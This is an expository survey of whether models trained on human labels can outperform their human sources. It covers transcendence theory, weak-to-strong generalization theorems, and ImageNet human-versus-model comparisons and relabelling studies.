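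An image classifier normally reports the class with the highest probability, so it already does what low-temperature sampling does for a language model. Proposition 1 therefore doesn't limit its top-1 accuracy. That accuracy depends on whether the right label is also the most common one, and the ceiling argument gives no reason to think it isn't.

Proposition 1 also assumes that the experts are equally likely to answer every question. This is unrealistic, because lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do. *Transcendence* notes that a model might beat the experts without low temperatures if this assumption is dropped. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, work out a condition for two experts, a and b. Drawing in proportion to the learned probabilities can beat both only if the average of

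(score of a − score of b) × (share of answers from a − share of answers from b)

is positive, meaning that each expert tends to answer more of the questions they are better at. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90 percent of the time in their own field and 30 percent in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of questions from the two fields, each scores 60. If each wrote 80 percent of the text in their own field, the mixture is right 78 percent of the time in both (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30), which beats them both without any change of temperature. This is skill selection, in which the model follows those who are good at each kind of question.

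The condition is necessary but not always sufficient. When the experts' overall scores differ, the average also has to be larger than the difference between them. The average can be negative if people write most about subjects they misunderstand. Abreu and colleagues think selection is needed because people outside a field often share misconceptions about it, and voting doesn't cancel these out.

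The propositions in *Transcendence* cover only the kinds of question that the experts have answered. The paper adds that denoising gives no evidence that a model could produce solutions human experts couldn't devise. Skill generalization, in which a model combines what its sources know into an answer that none of them gave, needs further assumptions about how the model learns. Abreu and colleagues argue that it can happen if combining separate facts is simpler for the model than memorising every combination.

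### When most labellers make the same mistake

Suppose that 90 percent of labellers recognise a husky when it stands on grass, but 70 percent call it a wolf when it stands in snow. An ideal learner that can tell the two backgrounds apart will label every husky on grass correctly but label every husky in snow a wolf, even though 30 percent of the labellers were right about those.

If 20 percent of the husky photographs show snow, the average labeller labels 78 percent of all the husky photographs correctly and the model 80 percent. If 25 percent show snow, the two are level. If 30 percent show snow, the labeller scores 72 percent and the model 70 percent. Someone who knows huskies well and gets 95 percent right with or without snow easily beats the model in all three cases.

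The pattern of the mistakes matters more than how many there are. In the first case, only 22 percent of the labels are wrong, compared with 80 percent in the ten-class example, yet the model never becomes perfect. More labels from the same people would only make it more certain that the husky in snow is a wolf. Zhu and colleagues prove that where the most common label is wrong, no method that uses only the noisy labels can guarantee better results than guessing without further assumptions.

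Researchers have to measure how much human error is systematic. Zhu and colleagues made a rough estimate for CIFAR-10N, a set of small photographs in ten classes with labels from human annotators. They trained one simple classifier on the true labels and another on the human ones, then compared their predictions. In the noisiest version, 40 percent of the labels are wrong, but they conjecture that the label people most often give an image is wrong for at most 4 percent of the images. If so, most of the labeling mistakes can cancel out. The result might be quite different for dog breeds or snake species, which most people don't know well enough to label correctly.

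A model that can't tell snow from grass would do better on the huskies. If a fifth of the photographs show snow, 78 percent of the pooled labels are "husky", so the model would answer "husky" every time. The mistake disappears because the model can't represent it separately from the right answers. Theories of how a student can outperform its teacher develop this idea.

### Students that beat their teachers

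In weak-to-strong generalization, a stronger model, the student, learns from the labels of a weaker one, the teacher, and makes fewer mistakes than the teacher. The name comes from OpenAI's 2023 experiments on language models, in which the weak teacher stood in for people supervising a system more capable than they are. Since the teacher always gives the same answer to the same input, there may be no random noise to average out, and the improvement needs another explanation.

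#### Mistakes with correct neighbours

Lang and colleagues argue that a student can avoid some of its teacher's mistakes if it treats similar examples alike. Their example teacher is a crude rule that labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counted words could copy this rule exactly, including its mistakes. But suppose the student treats paraphrases alike. A favourable review that mentions a character's "horrible" crimes gets the wrong label, while many paraphrases of it without that word have no label or the right one. To copy the teacher's mistake, the student would also have to get those paraphrases wrong.

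Their theorem takes the reviews of one true class, positive or negative, that the teacher has labelled. If the student gives each review the same answer as its paraphrases, and some further conditions hold, then

student's error ≤ disagreement with teacher + α(1 − 3c/2)

where α is the teacher's error rate and c measures how widely the correctly labelled reviews have paraphrases among the mislabelled ones. When c is above 2/3, the last term is negative, so the student's error must be lower than its rate of disagreement with the teacher.

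Lang and colleagues tested this with a simple classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that represents the meaning of text. On negative reviews, the rule was wrong 11 percent of the time and the student 4 percent in the worst of five training runs. On positive reviews, c was lower and the theorem didn't guarantee an improvement. The student did not improve on the rule there, with an error of 35 percent against the rule's 33. On reviews that the rule hadn't labelled, the student's error was 16 percent for negative ones and 29 percent for positive ones, much better than guessing. These results match the theory well, but they come from one small task, and Lang and colleagues could only approximate c because finding its exact value takes too much computation.

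#### Mistakes that the student can't represent

For models that predict quantities, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

where both errors are average squared distances from the truth, and the misfit is the average squared distance between the student's predictions and the teacher's. Suppose a teacher prices houses. It sets every price £3,000 too high, then adds £4,000 for even house numbers and subtracts £4,000 for odd ones, which have nothing to do with the value. In thousands of pounds, its average squared error is 3² + 4² = 25. The student can only draw a straight line relating price to floor area, and the true prices lie on such a line. It can't reproduce the jumps between odd and even numbers, so it fits a line through the middle of the teacher's prices. Its misfit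 is 16 and its error is 9. The £3,000 remains, because a line that is £3,000 too high is still a line.

The proof is a version of Pythagoras's theorem. Of all the predictions the student could make, it makes the ones closest to the teacher's. If the truth is also among its possible predictions, and these form a convex set (any blend of two is also possible), the squared distances add up as in the example or better. The set is convex when developers train only the last, linear layer of a network, but generally not when they train the whole network. The result doesn't cover classification.

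The misfit is useful because developers can measure it without knowing the truth. In experiments on predicting properties of molecules, such as solubility, Charikar and colleagues found that students outperformed their teachers by about as much as their misfit. But when they swapped the models, so that the better one taught the worse one, the misfit matched how much worse the student was than its teacher. So disagreement with the teacher shows an improvement only if developers already have reason to think the student can represent the truth.

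#### Stopping before the student copies everything

A student that can represent the teacher's mistakes may still avoid some of them if training stops early. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies simple networks in which the student is much wider than the teacher. The student learns broad patterns in the teacher's answers first and the finer patterns, which contain many of the teacher's mistakes, much later. If the teacher's error is 1 percent of the size of the signal, the student's error can fall to around 0.01 percent, the square of the teacher's, but no lower. If training continues indefinitely, the student reproduces the teacher.

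These results apply to a mathematical approximation of the networks, although the approximation closely matches simulations. Getting the largest gain also requires stopping training at the right time, and when the target combines simple and complicated patterns, there may be no single time that suits them all. Another analysis, *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (2024), reports that in experiments, too, strong students sometimes learn to mimic a weak teacher's limitations.

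In other theorems, the student starts with an advantage. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that a student can compensate for a teacher that fitted its data too closely by using a stronger penalty on complicated solutions. In another of their models, the student learns the easy features of a task from the teacher and relies on its own earlier training for the hard ones. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) shows that a student's error can fall faster than its teacher's as the amount of data grows, and that it sometimes falls at the best possible rate even when the teacher's does not.

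#### Choosing between teachers

A student inherits only the mistakes it can represent, so the most accurate teacher isn't always the best one. In the house example, another teacher might get the average price right at every floor area but add or subtract £6,000 according to the house number. Its squared error would be 36, compared with 25 for the first teacher, but the same student would learn the true prices from it. Li and Cai prove that this can also happen with several teachers, and that weighting them by their own errors can be far from the best choice for the student. In their example, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

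A student that beats the combined labels it learned from hasn't necessarily beaten the best single teacher, which is what transcendence requires. Without any correct labels, a developer can't always determine which teachers to trust, even with unlimited data. A limited number of correct labels can make this possible, and the number needed depends on how many directions of error remain in doubt, not on how complicated the student is.

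These theorems give less reason to expect a model to correct mistakes that people share. If people label huskies in snow as "wolves", a powerful image model can learn to do the same, because it can easily tell snow from grass. Similarly, if everybody overvalues a sea view, a model trained on their estimates of house prices can learn to overvalue it too. The most reliable remedy is a source of answers that doesn't share the mistake, such as the dog's owner or the house's sale price.

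## The 2015 ImageNet result and later comparisons with people

In early 2015 a team at Microsoft reported that its image classifier had an error rate of 4.94 percent on ImageNet, compared with 5.1 percent for a person. The classifier had learned only from ImageNet's labels, so a clear win would have shown that a model trained on human labels can be more accurate than people. But the 5.1 percent came from a single person, and a later study with more people and better scoring reached a different result.

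### One annotator and 1,500 photographs

Russakovsky and colleagues got the 5.1 percent figure by having a person take the same test as the models. A web page showed one test image next to the list of 1,000 classes, with similar classes close together and 13 sample photographs for each. The annotator could scroll through the list or search it, then clicked on five classes. After practicing on 500 other images, the annotator labeled about one test image a minute, though many took much less time and identifying a breed of dog or species of monkey could take several minutes.

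This person made 76 mistakes on 1,500 images. GoogLeNet, the network that won the 2014 ImageNet competition, made 102 (6.8 percent) on the same images. If the two were equally accurate, the person would do this much better by chance only about 2 percent of the time, so Russakovsky and colleagues concluded that a trained person could still beat the best model. The second annotator, who had practised on only 100 images, missed 12.0 percent of 258 images. GoogLeNet missed 5.8 percent of them, so it had already passed human level in 2014 if this annotator is the standard.

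Russakovsky and colleagues also looked for the cause of each mistake by the first annotator and by GoogLeNet. The main causes were:

| Cause | Annotator (76 mistakes) | GoogLeNet (102 mistakes) |
|---|---|---|
| Similar breeds or species | 28 | 7 |
| Unaware that the class was an option | 18 | none |
| Several objects in the picture | 12 | 24 |
| Too few sample photographs | 4 | none |
| Object very small or thin | none | 22 |
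| Photo filter that changes colour or contrast | none | 13 |
| Drawing, toy, statue or shadow of the object | none | 6 |

The person's mistakes came mostly from a lack of knowledge. Someone who sees 13 black Kelpies may reasonably decide that a brown dog isn't one, although Kelpies can be brown. GoogLeNet more often failed to make out what was in the picture. A person who sees a few faint feathers near someone's hand can work out that the hand is holding a quill, but GoogLeNet often missed objects like that. Only 30 images were misclassified by both.

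### The network that scored 4.94 percent

The Microsoft result comes from He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*. Their networks pass an image through about twenty layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and then applies a simple function to each sum. The usual function turns every negative number into zero. He and colleagues replaced it with

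f(y) = y if y is positive, and a × y otherwise

where training adjusts the number a along with all the weights. In one of their large networks, this change lowered top-5 error from 6.51 to 6.28 percent, at almost no cost in computing.

Kaiming He and his colleagues also changed the random weights that training starts from. If each layer halves the size of the numbers passing through it, they are about four million times smaller after 22 layers, and the network can hardly learn. He's team calculated that random weights with a standard deviation of √(2/n), where n is the number of inputs to each sum, keep the size roughly steady. With these starting weights, they could train a 30-layer network that wouldn't train with an older method of choosing them. But the 30-layer network was less accurate than one with 14 layers, so extra depth doesn't explain the record.

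Neither change gave the networks any new information about the photographs. Kaiming He and colleagues used only the training images and labels that the competition supplied, and their error was still 1.7 percentage points below GoogLeNet's 6.7 percent. So the labels had not limited GoogLeNet's accuracy, and better training methods could get more out of the same human judgements.

The best single network in "Delving Deep into Rectifiers" had a top-5 error of 5.71 percent on the validation images. Combining six networks gave an error of 4.94 percent on all 100,000 test images. The competition's server calculated the second figure, since the test labels are secret.

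### How much the comparison can show

The gap between 4.94 and 5.1 is 0.16 percentage points, which on 1,500 images is two or three photographs. The usual 95 percent range for an error rate p measured on n images is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The annotator made 76 mistakes on 1,500 images, so the annotator's true error rate plausibly lies between about 4.0 and 6.2 percent. That range includes both the combined networks' score and the best single network's 5.71 percent, which is worse than the annotator's measured rate. Even if the combined networks' score were exact, a person would have to label about 72,000 images to distinguish a gap of 0.16 points from chance, which would take 1,200 hours at one image a minute.

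This range accounts only for chance in which images were sampled, not for the choice of person. That choice matters more, since the second annotator's error rate was more than twice the first's. It is also odd to compare six networks with one person. On the 204 images that both annotators labelled, GoogLeNet's error was 4.9 percent, twice that of the two people pooled.

Both scores also measure agreement with ImageNet's labels, which favours a system trained on them. The networks learned from more than a thousand labelled photographs of most classes, while the annotator had 500 practice images and the 13 samples. This advantage matters most where the label is partly a convention. For example, ImageNet has separate classes for "missile" and "projectile", and a photograph of a desk may be labelled as any of half a dozen objects. A network can learn which names tend to go with which kind of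 picture, even where nothing in the picture makes one name more correct than another. Allowing five guesses reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

Even a decisive win over the annotator would have shown only that a network can predict ImageNet's labels better than someone who had practised on a few hundred images. It wouldn't have been transcendence, because the annotator wasn't the source of the training labels either.

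Kaiming He and colleagues wrote that the result did not mean that machine vision outperforms human vision in general. They pointed out that machines still made obvious mistakes with everyday objects that people recognize easily. Their networks made no top-5 errors in 113 classes, but even with five guesses they missed 49 percent of the letter openers and 38 percent of the spotlights.

### Five trained labellers

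Shankar and colleagues set up a fairer comparison, which took about a year. They scored all the answers by multi-label accuracy. The five labellers were all co-authors, because it was hard to persuade anyone else to put in the time.

The labellers trained on images that weren't part of the test. They set themselves exercises on groups they found hard, such as terriers, monkeys or stingrays, with immediate feedback on each answer. They wrote a 400-page guide to telling classes apart and asked a dog-show judge with 20 years of experience for advice. During the test, they could consult the guide and 100 sample photographs of each class. Each person labelled 2,000 images over 28 days. The median image took 26 seconds, but some took as long as 40 minutes, and the median labeller spent 36 hours in total.

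Half of the images came from the original validation set and half from ImageNetV2, a new test set. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built ImageNetV2 by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They took Flickr photographs uploaded in about the same years and gave Mechanical Turk workers the same instructions.

The table gives multi-label accuracy in percent. The best model was trained on a billion Instagram images as well as ImageNet. The last column isn't in the paper, but it can be calculated to within about a point from the other scores and the number of classes (590 of objects and 410 of living things, nearly all animals).

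| | All, original | All, ImageNetV2 | Objects, original | Objects, ImageNetV2 | Living things, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 | 96 |
| Labeller A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 | 85 |
| Labeller B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 98.3 | 97.8 | 90 |
| Labeller C | 96.2 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 99.8 | 92 |
| Labeller D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 | 91 |
| Labeller E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 | 95 |

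On the original images, the best model of 2020 was about as accurate as the five labellers as a group. It was more accurate than labeller A and less accurate than labeller E, by margins that chance would not easily produce. Its differences from the other three were small enough that they could be due to chance. All five labellers were 3 to 9 percentage points more accurate than the models of early 2015, when the first claims of superhuman accuracy appeared, so those claims were premature on this measure and against people with this much training.

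Using authors as labellers has drawbacks. Labellers A, B and C had reviewed the test images when they compiled the lists of correct labels. They then stayed away from the images for six months, and D and E had never seen them. D and E both scored above the best model, so memory can't explain the whole result, though D's lead was only 0.2 points. A more serious problem is that the same people wrote the guide, took the test and judged the answers. They tried to limit this by mixing model answers in with their own for the final review. But when it was debatable whether an object belonged in a class, the labellers already knew how the reviewers would rule. This familiarity with the test's conventions had been the networks' advantage in 2015.

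These scores are also not typical of people. The five labellers studied dog breeds for two months before labelling the photographs, and they thought they could have improved further with more practice. An untrained person would do far worse on 1,000 classes.

### New photographs of the same things

Recht and colleagues tested dozens of models on ImageNetV2 and found that top-1 accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's top-1 accuracy fell from 83 to 72 percent, and its top-5 accuracy fell from 96 to 90 percent. Its top-5 error therefore rose from about 4 percent, below the often-cited human error of 5.1 percent, to about 10 percent. Recht and colleagues estimated that the drop equaled roughly five years of progress in the field.

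An obvious suspicion is that researchers had tuned their models to the old test images for so long that the scores no longer meant much. If so, the newest models should have lost the most. In fact they lost slightly less than older ones, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. On average,

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

so a one-point gain on the old images went with a gain of slightly more than a point on the new ones. Recht and colleagues think that the new photographs are just a little harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates from their pool, the models got almost exactly their old scores back.

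On the new photographs, each of the five labellers scored within one point of their accuracy on the original images, while the best model lost 5.9 points and fell below all of them. Every model that Shankar and colleagues tested lost at least 5 points, and training on a thousand times more images than ImageNet contains didn't close the gap. The distribution shift was mild, since both sets used the same website, classes and instructions to the workers. A model that matched people on the original photographs was clearly worse than they were on the new ones, so "human-level" described its performance only on the original set.

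### Objects and animals

Results also differed between objects and living things, which the overall scores don't show. On objects, every labeller beat the best model on both sets of images. Labeller C got 99.8 percent of the new photographs of objects right, compared with the model's 89.1 percent. On the original photographs of living things, the model scored higher than all five people, although its lead over labeller E was only a handful of images.

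The hardest images show the same pattern. All five labellers got the same ten images wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. There were 27 images that all 72 models in the study got wrong, and 19 of those were of objects, including a cup and a nail. Only two images, both of dogs, were misclassified by every person and every model.

It is fairly clear how the models got ahead on dogs. Hardly any of the owners behind ImageNet's dog labels could name all 118 breeds, but a network trained on all their photographs learns something from each of them. This is close to what the theory calls skill selection, because the people who label a given breed tend to know it. Nobody has tested the owners on the full set of breeds, so this doesn't prove transcendence, but it does explain how a model trained on human labels can outscore five people who studied for the test. The models have no such advantage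 on cups and nails, because nearly everyone already recognizes them.

Newer models have reduced the gap on objects. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) examined a much larger network, first trained on a Google collection of about three billion images. It scored 96.3 percent on the 20,000 validation images for which Shankar's team had listed the correct labels. A panel of five reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes and accepted, or couldn't rule out, nearly half of the network's answers. This raised its score to 97.9 percent overall and 98.0 percent on objects. The objects score is within the range of Shankar's five labellers, who scored between 97.0 and 99.1 percent. The comparison is loose, because the labellers saw only 1,000 of the original images and the panel didn't review their answers.

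A model can make as few mistakes as a careful person and still make some that hardly any person would. Vasudevan and colleagues thought a person who knew the classes would find about 40 percent of the network's remaining mistakes obviously wrong. In one, the network called pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle. In another, it answered "desktop computer" for a picture of a desk with a monitor and a mouse but no visible computer.

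### Distorted pictures

Until a few years ago, people were far better than models at recognising objects in damaged or distorted pictures. By 2025 the best models had caught up, at least when people had only a few seconds to look. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) points out that older tests were no longer a challenge because they used blur, noise and similar damage, which is common in the billions of web images that newer models train on. Li and colleagues therefore invented six distortions that hardly ever occur online. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of small pictures, another covers it with stickers, and a third redraws it as bent vertical lines. The others use digital glitches, overlapping shapes and a checkerboard of light and dark squares.

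Nineteen university students took the test in a dark laboratory and gave 11,400 answers in all. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, then had two seconds to choose one of 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat or chair. They could earn bonuses for good scores. Li and colleagues compared the students with 58 vision models, and tested the chatbots GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on some of the pictures.

The best student and the best model did about equally well on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, though people beat every model on the most extreme vertical lines. The best model did far better than the best student on stickers, shapes and the checkerboard. Most models still did worse than people on mosaics and glitches, so the result applies only to the leading models.

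The comparison favours the models in some ways. The top score among 58 models had more chances to be high than the top score among 19 people, and a different model could win under each distortion. The students also had far less time than Shankar's labellers, who could study a difficult photograph for half an hour. However, people only had to choose between 16 everyday classes, so they didn't have to identify dog breeds, which had been their main weakness.

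One experiment in the study shows a way past human performance that the ceiling argument overlooks. Li and colleagues took 336,000 ImageNet training photographs, distorted them and trained a large model on them with the original labels. Its accuracy on pictures covered with stickers rose from 24.6 to 67.4 percent, and on mosaics from 45.2 to 80.6. People had labelled those photographs when they were clear and easy to recognise. The model then learned to give the same answers for pictures in which people can hardly make anything out. Its labels were human, but they came from people working under much better conditions than those of the test. (Li and colleagues ran this experiment to check that the distorted pictures still held enough information, and they don't count it as a fair score.)

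People can still outperform models on some kinds of distorted images. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed an older set of experiments with 65 combinations of distortion and strength. They ranked each combination by how far it lowered human accuracy, in units of the normal spread between people, because strength settings for blur and contrast aren't comparable. On clear or almost clear images, the models were typically more accurate than people. Under heavy blur, people often did better. In the most extreme conditions, people were only guessing, so outperforming them there means little.

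### Different mistakes

If a model surpassed people only by averaging out their random slips, its remaining mistakes should be ones that many people also make. Researchers check this with a measure called error consistency:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement is the share of images on which two observers are both right or both wrong, and chance agreement is the share expected from their accuracies alone. A κ of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same images, and a κ of 0 means that their errors overlap no more than expected by chance. The first ImageNet annotator and GoogLeNet agreed on 92.1 percent of the images, but their high accuracies would produce 88.8 percent agreement by chance, so κ is only about 0.30.

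Models have become much more accurate since then, but their errors have not become much more like people's. Li and colleagues found values between 0 and 0.4 for student-model pairs. They suspect that the best models use many cues at once, probably including the object's background. Xu, Dickens and colleagues found that people's errors overlapped more with other people's errors than with any model's.

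*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) reports similar results for Gestalt grouping, the way people see separate elements as belonging together. People scored 71.9 percent and the best model, SigLIP, scored 83.8 percent. Fifteen of the 24 models scored higher than people, though only three did so by more than the margin of error. The agreement between different people's errors, measured by κ, was 0.49. GPT-5 came closest to that level of agreement with people, at 0.47, while SigLIP reached 0.37.

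These differences suggest that the models have learned more than a version of human perception with fewer errors. A model with a higher average score than a person still isn't a safe replacement on every image, because it gets some images wrong that people find easy.

### Seeing without naming

The ImageNet comparisons all test the naming of objects, which is only part of what people use vision for. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested people and models on 17 kinds of visual puzzle, with five examples of each. Many require looking carefully over a whole picture, for instance to count tangled loops, separate regions or shapes that occur only once. Three people averaged 96.1 percent, and the lowest score among them was 94.1 percent. The best of six leading models, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of the 85 puzzles, or 10.6 percent, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5 percent.

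The results date from July 2026, and scores on new tests can rise quickly once developers work on them. The sample is also small, although a gap of 85 points is too large to be chance. The gap supports the caution that He and colleagues expressed in 2015. The models that do best against people have learned from enormous numbers of pictures with names or captions, and they are good at naming things, but few captions on the web record details such as the number of loops in a tangle.

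## Relabelling studies: models against their own labels

Thousands of ImageNet's labels are wrong, so a model trained on such labels could be more accurate than they are and still make more mistakes than a careful person. To test whether models are more accurate than the labels, researchers collected new human judgements on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and scored both the models and the original labels against them. In 2020, the best models scored slightly higher than the labels. In a more thorough relabelling in 2026, the best model and the labels scored almost exactly the same.

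### Collecting the new labels

ImageNet's workers judged each label on its own, so they accepted "quill" for a photograph of a feather boa and "passenger car" for a school bus. Both labels seem reasonable until someone suggests a better one. Beyer and colleagues therefore wanted people to see competing labels side by side.

Nobody can consider 1,000 classes for every photograph, so the researchers used 19 models that differed in design and training to draw up a shortlist for each image. It contained the original label, every model's top prediction, and any other predictions that a model made with unusually high confidence. The shortlists averaged 13 candidates per image, which was too many to check. Five computer vision experts then labelled 256 images as a reference, and the researchers looked for a smaller group of models whose predictions still covered at least 97 percent of the experts'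 labels. Six models were enough, which reduced the average to 7.4 candidates.

All the models' predictions matched the original label on about half of the images, and the team kept those labels without further review. For the other 24,889 images, five crowd workers judged each candidate label, seeing up to eight at a time. They answered yes if they were 95 percent sure that the object was in the picture, no if they were 95 percent sure that it wasn't, and maybe otherwise.

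Beyer and colleagues combined the answers with Dawid and Skene's method. A simple majority vote would have found only 72 percent of the labels that the experts accepted. The combined answers gave 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The remaining 3,163 images had no candidate labels left, so the team excluded them. They called the new labels ReaL, for "reassessed labels". A model's ReaL accuracy is its multi-label accuracy on these 46,837 images.

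### Which models beat the labels

The table shows how often the original labels and some of the models agreed with the new labels, in percent.

| | Agreement with new labels | Agreement with original labels | Used images from outside ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models combined | 91.20 | 89.03 | Yes |
| Noisy Student | 90.55 | 88.38 | Yes |
| BiT-L | 90.54 | 87.55 | Yes |
| Original labels | 90.02 | 100 | |
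| Fix-ResNeXt-101 | 89.73 | 86.36 | Yes |
| Assemble ResNet-152 | 88.65 | 84.19 | No |
| ResNet-50 | 82.94 | 76.10 | No |

Only two single models beat the original labels, each by about half a percentage point, or 250 images. Combining them with Fix-ResNeXt-101 increased the lead to about 550 images. These gaps are small, but on so many images they are unlikely to be due to chance.

Both models that beat the labels had learned from more than ImageNet. BiT-L first trained on a large outside collection. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) describes Noisy Student's training as semi-supervised, meaning it also used photographs without human labels. The best model that learned from ImageNet alone, Assemble ResNet-152, was right on about 640 fewer images than the labels were. So the result doesn't show that a model trained on ImageNet alone can be more accurate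 than ImageNet's labels.

The extra images may have taught the models things that ImageNet's labels get wrong, or they may only have helped the models recognise which photographs are alike, so that more of the random mistakes in the labels cancelled out. Extra images weren't enough on their own, since Fix-ResNeXt-101 was also trained on some and still scored below the labels.

### Is the comparison fair?

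The models learned from ImageNet's training labels, but Beyer and colleagues compared them with its validation labels. Beating the validation labels is only evidence of beating the training labels if the two sets are about equally accurate. They probably are, because the same procedure produced both. After the team trained BiT-L on nine tenths of the training images, its predictions matched roughly 90 percent of the labels on the remaining tenth, close to its 87.6 percent on the validation images. But Volkov and colleagues, who relabelled the validation images in 2026, warn that the two sets differ in what their classes contain, and they make no claims about the training labels.

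Vasudevan and colleagues found 797 validation images that also appear in the training set, each with a different label there. ImageNet's makers had removed duplicates within each class but not between classes, so these images are not typical. Expert reviewers had already listed the correct labels for some of them, and about two thirds of those images' training labels were acceptable. So a photograph often had two labels because it had turned up in two searches, and both labels could be right.

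Another worry is that models helped to choose the shortlist of candidate labels, and a model got no credit for a correct answer that wasn't on it. BiT-L was one of the six models used to make the shortlist, so its first guess was always included, as was the original label. Noisy Student wasn't one of the six and scored the same as BiT-L, so being one of them can't have helped BiT-L much.

For animals, the procedure favoured the original labels. Crowd workers often can't tell similar species apart, so Beyer and colleagues counted the original label as a sixth rater's vote. The models still did better than the labels, even though every wrong label had one vote in its favour. However, the measure gives the models more freedom on cluttered pictures, because a model can name whichever object it recognises most easily, while the official label came from a search query.

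Volkov and colleagues also relabelled the images, using different annotators, and tested different models. Their seven annotators trained for the task, studied each class before labelling it, and consulted iNaturalist, a website with expert-checked photographs of wildlife. They also saw suggestions from models. They found something from ImageNet's classes in 48,114 of the images, and by their counts the original label fits 43,964 of those, or 91.4 percent. The best model tested, EVA-02, also scored 91.4 percent.

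EVA-02 and the original labels tie, but they disagree on many images. EVA-02 was right and the label wrong on about 1,400 images, and the reverse was true on about 1,400 others. Noisy Student, which beat the original labels in 2020, scored 90.5 percent here, almost a point below them, so whether it beats them depends on which new labels are the standard. EVA-02 also learned from large outside collections, so it is no better than Noisy Student as a test of what a model can learn from ImageNet's labels alone.

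Matching the labels is still an achievement, since people had looked at each of these photographs before accepting its label, and the models had to name the contents without a suggested label. But this doesn't show that the models were better than people, because people also made the judgements that exposed the wrong labels.

### Habits learned from the labels

Beyer and colleagues also found that the models had learned quirks of the labelling process. About 29 percent of the relabelled images show several objects from ImageNet's classes or fit a class that has a synonym. For these images, the team calculated how often a hypothetical guesser who knows every correct label and picks one at random would pick the official one.

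For images with the official label "desktop computer", a guesser who picks at random among the objects shown would match that label 29.9 percent of the time, because 87 percent of the images also show a monitor and 78 percent a keyboard. Noisy Student and Assemble ResNet-152 both picked the official label 71.1 percent of the time. On convertibles, Noisy Student matched the official label 97.6 percent of the time and the guesser 73.0 percent. On cucumbers, the figures were 93.2 and 74.2 percent.

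Some of this gap may arise because models name the main object in the picture. A search for "desktop computer" probably finds pictures in which the computer is more prominent than the monitor, so naming the main object would beat random guessing. But some ImageNet classes are practically duplicates, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". Someone looking at the picture has no reason to prefer either word, so a model that usually picks the official one must be relying on something other than what the object is.

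A model can learn the quirks of its labels and still be more accurate than they are. Suppose that 100 photographs each show a desk with a computer, a monitor and a keyboard. The original label is "desktop computer" for 70 of them, "monitor" for 15 and "keyboard" for 15. A model that always answers "desktop computer" matches 70 of these labels, while one that picks among the three at random matches about 33. Both score 100 against the new labels, which count all three answers as correct. Always answering "desktop computer" therefore raises the model's score on the original labels but doesn't affect its score on the new ones.

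Some labels are wrong, such as "quill" for a picture of a feather boa. If most of the feather boas in the training set are labelled correctly, the model learns to call them feather boas, and it classifies the mislabelled picture correctly. So the model can correct scattered mistakes while still copying a preference in the labels for one correct answer over another.

The habits affect the scores. A one-point gain on the original labels went with a gain of 0.86 points on the new ones among the less accurate half of the models, but only 0.51 points among the more accurate half. So by 2020, about half of each improvement on ImageNet's usual measure disappeared when people judged the answers again.

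Vasudevan and colleagues studied a network that labelled a picture "dishwasher" although it didn't show one. Of the ten most similar training images, eight showed cluttered dishes and no dishwasher. The network probably made the mistake because it had learned to apply the label to dishes alone.

If models learn the mistakes as well as the preferences in their labels, the models that depend most on ImageNet should do worst where its labels are wrong. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) found this pattern when they relabelled 625 of the classes for *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*. EVA-02 was the most accurate of 13 models overall but came twelfth, at 26.8 percent, on single-object pictures with wrong official labels. InternVL3.5, a general model for images and text, came eleventh overall but first on those pictures, at 39.0 percent. Part of the reversal is built into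 the test, because a model that usually agrees with the official labels must do badly on images chosen because those labels are wrong. The pictures are also hard, and even the best model got most of them wrong.

### Mistakes that survive expert review

Of the 676 apparent mistakes that Vasudevan's panel reviewed, 221 were answers that nobody had judged before, because no earlier model had given them. The panel decided that in 140 of these cases the model was right or the official label was wrong. A second model, Greedy Soups, gave another 198 new answers, and the panel accepted 82 of them. Newer models therefore score too low when they are graded against lists of correct labels compiled from older models' guesses.

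Most of the mistakes that remained after the review were small. In 64 percent of them, the first network confused two similar classes, such as two breeds of large white dog. In another 14 percent, the object didn't belong to any ImageNet class and the network gave it the nearest available name, for instance by calling a chinchilla a hamster. Misleading surroundings, as in the dishwasher case, explained another 14 percent, and unusual examples of a class explained the remaining 8 percent.

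The review also allows a comparison with labeller E, the most accurate of the five people in Shankar's study. The table gives multi-label accuracy (%) after the panel's corrections, on the 1,000 validation images that E labelled.

| | All | Objects | Living things |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network (ViT-3B) | 97.8 | 98.1 | 97.4 |
| Greedy Soups | 98.6 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| Labeller E | 97.4 | 99.0 | 95.4 |

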